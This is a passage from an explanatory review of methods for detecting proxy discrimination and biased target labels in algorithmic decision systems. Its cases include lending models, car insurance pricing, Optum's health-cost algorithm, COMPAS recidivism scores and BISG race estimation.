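Sharma compared the test with older measures on invented data, where the right answer is known. One experiment used 10,000 people, a fifth of them in the group, and a numerical feature with a "local pocket", a narrow range near the middle that contained mostly members, while the rest contained few. With the strength of the pocket set to 40, the correlation between feature and group was 0.02 and the AUC was 0.52, both close to what an irrelevant feature would give. The new test found a region in which the group's share was 0.86, above the threshold of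 0.826. With the strength set to 19, exactly the level the test was supposed to catch, it found a share of only 0.78 and missed the pocket, so it can overlook borderline cases.

The comparison slightly understates what AUC can detect. Sharma calculated it by ranking people on the raw value of the feature, which can't work when the group's members are in the middle of the range. A decision tree trained on the same feature could isolate the pocket and would reach an AUC of about 0.72. Mutual information also responded to the pocket, but very different proxies can get the same score. The score was 0.014 both for a smooth, weak proxy of strength 2 and for a rare value of strength 100 that only 1% of people had, so no single cut-off could accept the first and reject the second.

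On the Adult dataset, the test identified individual countries of birth as proxies. The Philippines, for instance, was a proxy for Asian or Pacific Islander because 95% of the 295 people born there belonged to that group. The United States had the highest mutual information with the group because people born there are less likely to be Asian, but that association is little help in finding proxies.

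Some flags are harder to accept. The test flagged Ecuador as a proxy for the racial category "Other" because 27% of the 45 people born there were in it, compared with just 0.8% of the whole dataset. A model that marked down everyone born in Ecuador would mostly harm people outside that category.

The result also depends on *B*, which the developer chooses. In census data from California, Sharma used a *B* of 3 and found that having no high-school diploma was a proxy for "some other race", because the cautious estimate of the group's share was 29% and the threshold was 28%. With a *B* of 19, the threshold would have been about 72%, and education would have passed easily. The size of the regions matters too, since small ones produce more false alarms and large ones dilute the pockets. Like correlation, the test examines one feature at a time, so the bank's nine weak features would probably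 all pass. Sharma acknowledges this and suggests also checking outcomes for disparate impact. The paper also describes a way to adjust a flagged feature instead of deleting it.

### Association and influence together

A feature could fail every test described so far even if the model ignores it. In 2017, Datta and colleagues proposed a stricter definition for models that sort people into categories. They defined a proxy as a part of the model's calculation that is associated with the group and also influences the output. They measured influence by replacing that part's value for one person with its value for another person drawn at random, and checking how often the decision changed.

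Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the idea to models that add up weighted features. A part of such a model can be any selection of its terms, including fractions of them. Two numbers describe each part:

association = (correlation between the part and the group)²

influence = variance of the part / variance of the whole score

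Variance measures how much a quantity differs from person to person. The model uses a proxy if some part of the model exceeds the thresholds for both association and influence.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding points for their debts, their postcode and the supermarket where they shop. Debts are unrelated to membership of the protected group. Postcode and supermarket each have a correlation of 0.63 with membership, and are related to each other only through it. The lender sets the thresholds at 0.5 for association and 0.3 for influence.

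| Part of the score | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0 | 0.44 |
| Postcode | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Supermarket | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Postcode and supermarket together | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Whole score | 0.32 | 1 |

Each feature passes the test on its own. The full score also passes, because the debts weaken its association with the protected group. Only postcode and supermarket together exceed both thresholds. A part of the score can include a fraction of a feature's contribution, so there are infinitely many parts to check, but Yeom and colleagues showed that a standard optimisation method can search them efficiently.

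They also explain why comparing average scores isn't enough. Imagine a policing model that gives one race higher risk scores than it should. Its developer arbitrarily lowers the scores of some members of that race until the groups' averages match, but the members whose scores stayed the same are no better off. Their test still finds the original biased calculation inside the adjusted model.

The lender can exempt a feature it considers a business necessity and search only for proxies that don't depend on it. Yeom and colleagues tried this on two sets of law enforcement data. In one, the strongest remaining proxy was much weaker than the strongest overall, so the exempted input accounted for much of the problem. People can then debate whether that input is justified, which is more manageable than debating whether the whole model is fair. The method works only for linear models, and someone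 has to choose the thresholds, as with Sharma's *B*.

For other kinds of model, a developer can change the suspected proxy for one person, run the model again and see whether the score changes. This can understate the proxy's role. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing only an applicant's degree subject barely changes the score. But software engineering students start programming earlier than most people, so an applicant with a different degree would have had different experience too. A causal test by Kilbertus and colleagues includes such indirect effects and could detect that the model discriminates through degree subject. The test requires a diagram of what causes what, and errors in the diagram can make the result wrong.

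Another approach starts from a single decision. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for a minimal set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever the rest of the application says. They then check whether those facts could be true only of one group. In their example from a German credit dataset, the model rates a man called Yahya as a good risk. The facts that guarantee this rating include that he is single and wants a car loan, and the data contain no single woman who wants one. The explanation can therefore apply only to men, although it doesn't mention sex. This is a neat way to explain one decision to one applicant, but it is fragile, because the explanation might no longer be exclusive to men if the data included even one unmarried woman who wanted a car loan.

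### Refitting the model with the group included

Insurance regulators have become interested in a test that uses price quotes and doesn't require access to the insurer's model. The auditor collects quotes and fits two regressions. The first predicts the price from the suspected proxy and other accepted risk factors, and the second adds group membership. If the weight on the suspected proxy changes in the second regression, its weight in the first included some of the effect of group membership.

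Suppose premiums rise by $2.00 for each point on an index of local risk, but by only $1.60 once the regression includes a column for minority neighbourhoods. The weight on the index has fallen by $0.40, or 20%. This drop is the product of influence, which is the price difference between minority and other neighbourhoods at the same risk, and association, which is the rate at which minority neighbourhoods become more common as risk rises. For example, if minority neighbourhoods pay $100 more at the same risk, and each extra point of risk raises the chance that a neighbourhood is a minority one by 0.4 percentage points, the drop is $100 × 0.004 = $0.40. If either number were zero, the weight would not change.

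Huang and Hooker (2026) argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that auditors have been using the wrong formula to test whether the shift in weight between two regressions is larger than chance would produce. The usual formula treats the regressions as if they came from separate samples. But both use the same quotes, so most of the random variation affects both weights alike and cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from the other. The usual formula therefore makes the shift look much less certain than it is.

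They applied their correction to car insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 insurers across 923 zip codes in Illinois. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The suspected proxy was the state's figure for insurance losses per vehicle in each zip code, and the group variable recorded whether at least half the residents were non-white. All 34 insurers showed a significant shift under the corrected formula, while none did under the usual one. The corrected formula also reduced the margin of error by 92% on average. Farmers Automobile had the largest shift, a 22.2% change in the weight, which was 1.07 standard errors under the usual formula and 12.59 under the corrected one.

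With estimates this precise, even trivial shifts are statistically significant, so Huang and Hooker flag an insurer only if the weight also changes by more than 10%. Sixteen of the 34 insurers exceeded that threshold. Huang and Hooker chose 10% by their own judgement, and they say a regulator should set such a threshold before looking at the data.

These results are more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging the insurers. The loss figures were from 2012–2014 and the quotes from 2017, and the loss figures covered all insurers together, not each company's own claims. If minority neighbourhoods have higher costs that the state's figure doesn't capture, the weight would shift for that reason too. The data also describe neighbourhoods, not individual drivers. A more basic limit is that the test works worst for the most blatant proxies. If a feature matched group membership perfectly,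 the second regression could not separate their effects.

### How lenders use the tests

U.S. lenders have been checking their models for discrimination longer than almost anyone else. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders do this. A lender usually begins by rating how risky a model is. Models that approve loans or set interest rates get the closest scrutiny, because they affect customers most directly.

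Staff then review the features by hand, removing protected attributes and asking whether each remaining feature has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. Next, they look for features that correlate highly with a protected attribute. Many lenders record the results in red, yellow and green lists. Red features are banned from models, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

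Expert reviewers can catch problems that a correlation can't, such as a feature that predicts repayment for no reason anyone can explain, but they also let through features they are used to. Nobody has told lenders how high a correlation is too high. One lawyer complained to Black and colleagues that regulators had given "no concrete, crispy, guidance". An engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law covers other attributes.

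The way lenders organise the work can make the tests less useful. Many keep data on race and sex from the people who build the models, so that nobody can use it as an input. A separate team runs the tests, and in some firms the builders may not see the results. One engineer described being told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its builders a tool that estimates bias automatically, but limited how often they could use it, because with enough runs they could have worked out the hidden demographic data.

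Because single-feature tests miss combinations of features, lenders also compare outcomes between groups for their riskiest models. These comparisons have had less regulatory backing since the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rules. Black and colleagues point out that the change doesn't settle what the credit statute prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the statute as covering disparate impact. If lenders cut back on comparing outcomes, they will have to rely more on single-feature tests, which are poorly suited to replace those comparisons.

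### What makes a feature a proxy

A statistical test can show that a feature correlates with a group, but people disagree about when that makes the feature a proxy. If correlation were enough, lenders would have to give up credit scores, which differ clearly between racial groups, and almost nobody in the industry thinks they should. Sharma suggests using such accepted features as reference points when choosing *B*. This is practical, but features that lenders already use will then tend to pass the test.

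In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) compares several stricter definitions using a case she calls unintentional redlining. A bank trains a model without any data on race. The model uses postcode to predict repayment and, as a result, turns down Black and Latino applicants disproportionately often, though nobody at the bank intended this. If a proxy is defined by correlation, postcode is a proxy for race.

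Under Prince and Schwarcz's narrower definition, a proxy predicts the outcome only because it reveals who belongs to the protected group. Sharma attributes a similar definition to the Federal Reserve. Credit scores don't count as proxies under this definition, because they help to predict repayment among people of the same race. The definition works well for a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information but uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Joining the support group doesn't make anyone ill, so membership predicts claims only because it reveals the gene. But postcode doesn't count as a proxy either, because it reflects wealth and income as well as race and would still predict repayment if the bank compared only people of the same race.

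The refitting test is based on this view but applies it much more loosely. Taken strictly, the definition requires a feature's weight to fall to about zero when the regression includes the group. The largest fall among the Illinois insurers was 22.2%, so local risk would not count as a proxy at any of them. Sharma's separate objection is that the definition depends on the target, so the same feature could be a proxy in a model of repayment but not in a model of fraud. This may be true, even though it is inconvenient for a lender that wants one list of banned features.

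Under the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's historical definition, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination against a group explains why it picks out the people it does, even if the feature and the group are not correlated today. Postcode qualifies, since discrimination helped to determine who lives where. The Facebook group does not, because people with a genetic disease would want to meet each other even if society had always treated them well. Credit scores might well qualify, if discrimination in jobs and housing helps to explain who has a low one, so this definition could bring back the problem that the previous one solved.

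The test in US constitutional law depends on intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs, at a time when about 98% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had chosen the preference because it would disadvantage women, and not merely despite that effect. By this standard, postcode is not a proxy, because the bank did not intend any harm, and hardly any feature that a training algorithm selects by itself could be one. The CFPB's new credit rule takes a similar approach.

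European courts instead look for an "inextricable link" between the feature and the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with a British case about a swimming pool that gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule didn't mention sex, but everyone it disadvantaged was a man aged 60 to 64. The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict than the British courts about an exact match, but it has still refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin. Postcode is a weaker indicator of ethnic origin, so it would probably fail too.

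Hellman thinks all of these describe ways people really use the word, and that no further fact could show which is correct. For her, the practical question that matters is whether the law should treat a decision based on this feature as if it were based on race. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why race has special protection. Someone who thinks discrimination means acting for a certain reason will accept only intentional proxies. Hellman thinks it is enough that race is among the causes of the decision. She also thinks race and sex are protected because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. On this view, a feature is a proxy if using it would send a similarly demeaning message.

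Hellman counts a women's college as a proxy for sex because turning down its graduates, as Amazon's tool reportedly did, means much the same as turning down women. She does not count having parents who didn't go to college as a proxy for race, even if a university prefers such applicants in order to admit more Black and Latino students, because that preference does not demean anyone in the way that a racial preference might. Postcode falls between these two cases, and she considers it a plausible proxy because people know the history of redlining and that history affects what it means to refuse a loan by neighbourhood.

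Her approach explains why postcode troubles people more than other features that are just as closely correlated with race. It is also the hardest to turn into a procedure, because a lender can calculate a correlation or refit a regression but has to interpret what a refusal expresses. The lender also has an interest in interpreting it generously.

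## Testing whether the predicted outcome is a biased measure

A model can pass every test for proxy features and still discriminate, because those tests examine its inputs and the bias may be in its target. Measures of accuracy can't reveal this label bias, since they compare predictions with the recorded outcome, which is assumed to be correct. To detect it, a developer needs evidence about people that does not come from the target.

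*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health care organisations, describes a way to test whether the predicted outcome is a biased measure. Before looking at any data, the auditor states what the decision is really about. In the guide's example, an auditor asks a hospital team what its "risk engine" predicts. The team answers "risk", and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year. When the auditor asks how the team uses the scores, it says it offers extra help to patients whose health is likely to get worse. The decision is therefore about future health needs, which no database has a column for.

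Next, the auditor lists the recorded outcomes that could stand for health needs, such as total costs, emergency care costs or the number of chronic illnesses. Third, the auditor takes people from different groups who have the same score and compares them on a measure that the model was not trained to predict and that is closer to what the decision is about. If one group is sicker at the same score, the model is biased against it. Finally, the developer retrains the model on a better target and repeats the comparison. If no better target exists, the *Playbook* recommends collecting new data or taking the model out of use.

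### Health costs and health needs

The best-known use of this procedure examined commercial software that US hospitals use to pick patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The industry estimates that such software scores about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used products. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the software's inputs, scores and target, which outside researchers rarely get to see.

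The software used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It also asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

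The software predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The software would therefore have passed the usual calibration check, which compares scores with the target. It failed only when the researchers compared the same scores with illness instead of cost.

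Both results can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active conditions but cost only 12% more. If a hypothetical hospital spends $3,000 per condition on White patients and $2,400 on Black patients, a correct forecast of $12,000 means four conditions for a White patient and five for a Black patient. A model that predicts cost more accurately will reproduce this difference more closely.

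The spending gap has several likely causes. Even with insurance, poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Black patients also had lower spending on surgery and specialists but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

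To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

We can't expect a real model to achieve that, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also trained three new models on two thirds of the data. The models differed only in their targets, and none used race as an input. The table shows what share of each outcome in the remaining third came from the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

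| Target used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the selected patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last, even though the models perform similarly on every outcome, including the two that each was not trained to predict. A hospital that compared the models only by accuracy might therefore miss how much the choice of target matters.

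Cost was a defensible outcome to predict because the programmes are partly meant to save money, costs are easy to find in insurance claims, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the ten most widely used products. The argument against predicting cost is that the programmes work mainly by preventing health crises and can raise spending on primary care.

### Whether diagnoses are any better

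A count of chronic conditions is also an indirect measure of health. A condition is recorded only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it, so poor access to care could distort the count much as it distorts costs.

If Black patients are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, though, the count makes them look healthier than they are, and the true gap at equal scores is wider than 4.8 to 3.8. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94), which gives some support for this. But they also made more emergency visits, where doctors can diagnose illness as well, so a wider gap is likely but not certain.

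Obermeyer and colleagues also had measurements that don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, poorer kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. The difference in blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg, which other research associates with a 7.6% difference in death rates. The difference in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points, which is associated with a 30% difference in death rates. These figures leave out people who never see a doctor, because somebody has to order a blood test. But Black patients probably were sicker, because it would be odd for access to care alone to push all five measurements in the same direction.

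These replies support the finding of bias better than they support the new target. A model trained to predict recorded diagnoses will still rank undiagnosed patients too low. Recorded diagnoses are a better target than cost, and the researchers planned to move on to a target that combined several measures of health.

A deeper objection is that the sickest patients may not gain the most from the programme. An ideal target would be how much each patient would benefit from joining, but nobody can observe this directly because it would require seeing the same patient both with and without the programme. Hospitals assume that patients with greater need benefit more, and the study uses the same assumption.

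### Whether the product changed

After finishing their study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the software's inputs and training process but had it predict an index combining cost and health instead of cost alone. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

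The study did not name the software, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told the company to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was correct, but it did not address the complaint that the product discriminated.

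The company's other defence was that the score is only one of several things hospitals should consider, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the industry analyst Cynthia Burghard likewise asked whether the fault lay with the tool or with one hospital's use of it. In the study, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme after doctors had considered them were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors had made almost no difference to the share of Black patients. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. Other hospitals might do better, as Burghard suggested, but the manufacturer's own test found the bias in the scores nationwide.

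No good public evidence shows that hospitals received a corrected version. The study described a collaboration with the manufacturer and a hope of including the improvements in a future round of development. In his written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He did not name them, so it is unclear whether Impact Pro was among them. The 84% figure comes from tests on the manufacturer's data, and nobody has published a comparable figure for patients' access to care.

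Obermeyer also told the senators that developers often advertise cost predictors as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs", and that public health programmes should refuse to pay for products described that way. A buyer who knew that a product predicted cost could at least ask whether cost was the right thing to predict for the decision.

### Comparing targets on a small sample

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare targets because they had records from nearly 50,000 patients and trained a full model for each target. A more recent method, AEquity, is designed to help developers detect a biased target with much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the same three targets with 1,024 patients, half Black and half White.

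AEquity uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's record into a short summary and tries to rebuild the record from it. The network's errors shrink as it trains on more patients from a group. AEquity uses the curve of error against number of patients to estimate how many patients the network needs to learn the group's patterns, and reports the base-2 logarithm of that number. The developer calculates this value separately for the Black and White patients whom a target places in the high-risk category. If the target picks out similar patients in both groups, the two values should be close.

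With total costs as the target, the values for high-risk patients differed by 0.47 between the two groups (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Since 2 to the power of 0.47 is about 1.39, the network needed roughly 39% more patients to learn one group than the other. With chronic conditions as the target, the difference was not distinguishable from zero (−0.04 to 0.16). AEquity identified the same target as the original study, using about 3% of the available data. Among low-risk patients, the differences were significant for all three targets but smallest for chronic conditions.

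This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which target they should find. The method also measures how hard each group's records are to learn, which can differ between groups for reasons other than label bias. When Gulamali and colleagues applied it to a national health survey, the gap between Black and White people was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five, so they concluded that five-year mortality was the less biased target. But records of who has died seem unlikely to be much more biased after one year than after five. More likely, the people who die soon differ from those who die later, in ways that vary between the groups.

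AEquity may be useful for screening candidate targets, but a developer would still have to list the candidates and explain any difference AEquity detected. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who finds a distorted target will need new, reliable labels, which can be expensive and slow to obtain.

### Re-arrest and reoffending

An independent measure is much harder to find in criminal justice. COMPAS, sold by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Nobody can observe all reoffending, so researchers judge the scores against arrest records.

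ProPublica journalists obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They treated a score above 4 as high risk. Both kinds of error favoured White defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had high scores. Among those who were, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had low scores.

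Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, as measured by positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are real cases. ProPublica's own analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), supported this, with high scores correct for 63% of Black and 59% of White defendants. A separate group of researchers, Flores and colleagues, found that the scores were also well calibrated.

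Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides' findings follow from the same arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group who are real cases, which here means people with a new arrest. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Then

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The formula can be derived by counting people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a model has a PPV and a true positive rate of 70% in both.

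| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged, if 70% are real cases | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged by mistake | 150 | 90 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 700 = 13% |

The formula gives the same answers: 0.5/0.5 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.30 for group A, and 0.3/0.7 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.129 for group B. More members of group A have a new arrest, so the model flags more of them, and 30% of those flags are mistakes. The false positive rate for group A also divides those mistakes by a smaller number, because group A has fewer members without a new arrest.

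If two groups have different base rates and the model has the same PPV in both, its true positive rates or its false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are trivial or unrealistic, such as a model that never flags anyone by mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for calibrated scores. Neither theorem depends on how the model works or whether it uses race, so changing the features cannot avoid the conflict.

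In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. With these base rates, PPVs of 63% and 59%, and true positive rates of 72% and 52%, the formula gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica reported.

A developer can choose which measure to equalise, but equalising one can make the model miss many more real cases. To bring group A's false positive rate down to group B's while keeping the PPV at 70%, the model would have to flag only 30% of A's real cases instead of 70%. Chouldechova found nearly the same result in the Broward data, where equalising false positive rates at White defendants' PPV would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest. In some cases she prefers to let the PPVs differ.

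A gap in error rates can lead to longer sentences for one group. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives defendants with high scores the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would then get longer sentences on average than White defendants. The difference is the range between the two sentences times the gap in false positive rates. With a range of 12 months and ProPublica's rates, that is 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months. Criminal history does not explain the whole gap in false positive rates. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

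The figures for Broward County also contain an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied a cut-off date incorrectly and kept too many people with new arrests in its data. Correcting this lowered the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes the PPVs, which depend on the share of people in the data who had new arrests. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated within one outcome group. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but many researchers have reused the faulty dataset.

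### What the theorem leaves open

The base rate in the theorem's formula is a rate of arrest. The PPV and the true positive rate also depend on arrests, since a person counts as a real case only if the police made a new arrest. The formula would hold even if those arrests were badly biased, so it is not enough to defend COMPAS by saying that Black defendants' higher base rate makes a higher false positive rate unavoidable.

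Chouldechova acknowledges that comparing recorded reoffending rates between groups may be misleading if the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group. In 2015, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people who reoffend never appear in the data.

Suppose 60% of people in each of the two invented groups really reoffend, and the police catch five in six reoffenders in group A but only half in group B. The police will record base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the table, even though the groups reoffend at the same rate. The true positive rates of 70% in both groups are also wrong, because they count only the reoffenders who were caught. In group B, the model flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders who were caught. Another 300 escape arrest, and at most 90 of them can be among the people counted as false positives, so the model flags at most 300 of the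 group's 600 reoffenders, or 50%. In group A it flags at least 350 of 600, or 58%. The model therefore misses a larger share of reoffenders in the group that the police watch less, even though the recorded true positive rates are equal.

This example assumes that everyone the police arrest is guilty. Wrongful arrests would distort the records in the other direction by counting innocent people as reoffenders. The *Playbook* describes both arrests and convictions as distorted measures of what people want to know. Software that predicts where crime will happen has the same weakness.

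The researchers could check health costs against blood tests. No equivalent test shows whether someone has committed a crime without being caught, so we cannot tell from the Broward data how much of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from behaviour and how much from policing. Obermeyer's advice about cost predictors would still help. If Northpointe and the courts described a COMPAS score as a forecast of arrest, a judge would at least know to ask how policing affects who gets arrested.

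### How much harm biased labels do

Since nobody knows how biased real arrest records are, researchers have added a known amount of bias to a dataset and measured the effects. Ceccon and colleagues did this in eight settings drawn from seven datasets, including the two mentioned earlier, sex in Adult and race in COMPAS. They changed, or "flipped", the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes in the training data. In another experiment, they removed members of that group instead. The test data was unaltered and always included both groups.

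The table gives the gap in true positive rates in percentage points. A positive gap means the model recognised a smaller share of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes than of the other group's. The table orders the settings by how well the other features predict group membership, measured by AUC.

| Data (groups compared) | AUC for group membership | Gap with unaltered training data | Gap with the group removed | Gap with all its favourable outcomes flipped |
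|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (sex) | above 0.99 | 1 | 6 | 48 |
| Adult (marital status) | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 63 |
| Violent crime rates (race) | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 67 |
| Adult (sex) | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin photographs (skin type) | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 28 |
| German credit (age) | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 25 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| US employment (race) | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing the disadvantaged group entirely widened the gap significantly in only two settings, chest X-rays and sex in Adult, and narrowed it for marital status. Removing only 80% of the group changed no gap by more than 3 points. This is probably because the features predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups, so a model can learn the pattern from either.

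Flipping labels did far more harm. With all the favourable outcomes flipped, the gap grew significantly in six of the eight settings. The four largest gaps were in the four settings with the strongest proxy features, and the two settings without significant growth had the weakest proxies. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing features one at a time, flipping labels did less harm, especially in Adult.

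These results suggest that collecting more training data about the disadvantaged group, a common remedy for bias, may not help if the new records have the same biased labels. Ceccon and colleagues also argue that it can be better to leave the group out of training altogether when even a fifth of its favourable labels are wrong. Leaving it out narrowed the gap in six of the eight settings, but usually by less than the variation between repeated runs. Only the 13-point reduction for marital status stands out clearly. They more cautiously advise saving scarce, carefully labelled data for testing models, and trying several targets.

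Representation still matters when the pattern itself differs between groups. The *Playbook* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. They are less accurate for Black patients, probably because developers relied mainly on data from White patients. In such cases, the target is right, but the developer needs more varied data.

The experiments also used a simple kind of label bias. Ceccon and colleagues flipped outcomes in only one direction, and flipping every favourable outcome is an extreme case. Real errors may be concentrated among certain people, such as patients who live far from a hospital, and a model might learn those errors more or less easily than the simulated ones. The study divided people into only two groups at a time, and the results for the German credit dataset varied too much between runs for the smaller changes to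 be informative.

Ceccon and colleagues also proposed a way to detect label bias without any clean data, by comparing how well a model separates favourable from unfavourable outcomes in each group. The measure rose in most datasets as they flipped more labels, but barely changed in COMPAS. They acknowledge that such methods may not be able to tell biased records from real differences between groups.

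Their experiments measure only the bias they added. The "unaltered" test data are the original records, including any errors they already contained. For COMPAS, those records are the same Broward County arrests.

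## Checking for bias when group membership is not recorded

To compare outcomes between groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to which group, and many organisations don't record this. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) says this is usually because the organisation never asked, people declined to answer, or its records are inconsistent. As early as 1988, the St George's inquiry recommended asking applicants about racial origin, but the law doesn't always allow this. US lenders must record race for mortgage applications, but federal rules generally bar them from collecting it for other consumer credit. A car lender therefore generally can't collect the data it would need to check whether it is illegally discriminating by race.

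### Estimating race from a name and an address

When race is not recorded, US lenders usually estimate it from a person's surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed the method, and the CFPB later used it to look for discrimination in lending. It combines two public US census tables, one showing the racial make-up of people with each common surname and the other showing the racial make-up of each area.

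Suppose an applicant's surname gives a 30% chance of belonging to group A and a 70% chance of belonging to group B. Members of A are four times as likely as members of B to live in the applicant's block. BISG multiplies each surname probability by the relative chance of living there, which gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for A and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for B. The estimate for A is its share of the total, 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.7), or 63%. In general,

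P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

When race is not recorded, auditors deliberately use proxies such as surname and postcode to estimate it. These proxies are suspect as inputs to a lending model because they reveal race, which is also why they are useful for checking the model. The estimates are meant only for comparing groups, so the lender has to keep them out of the model that makes the decisions.

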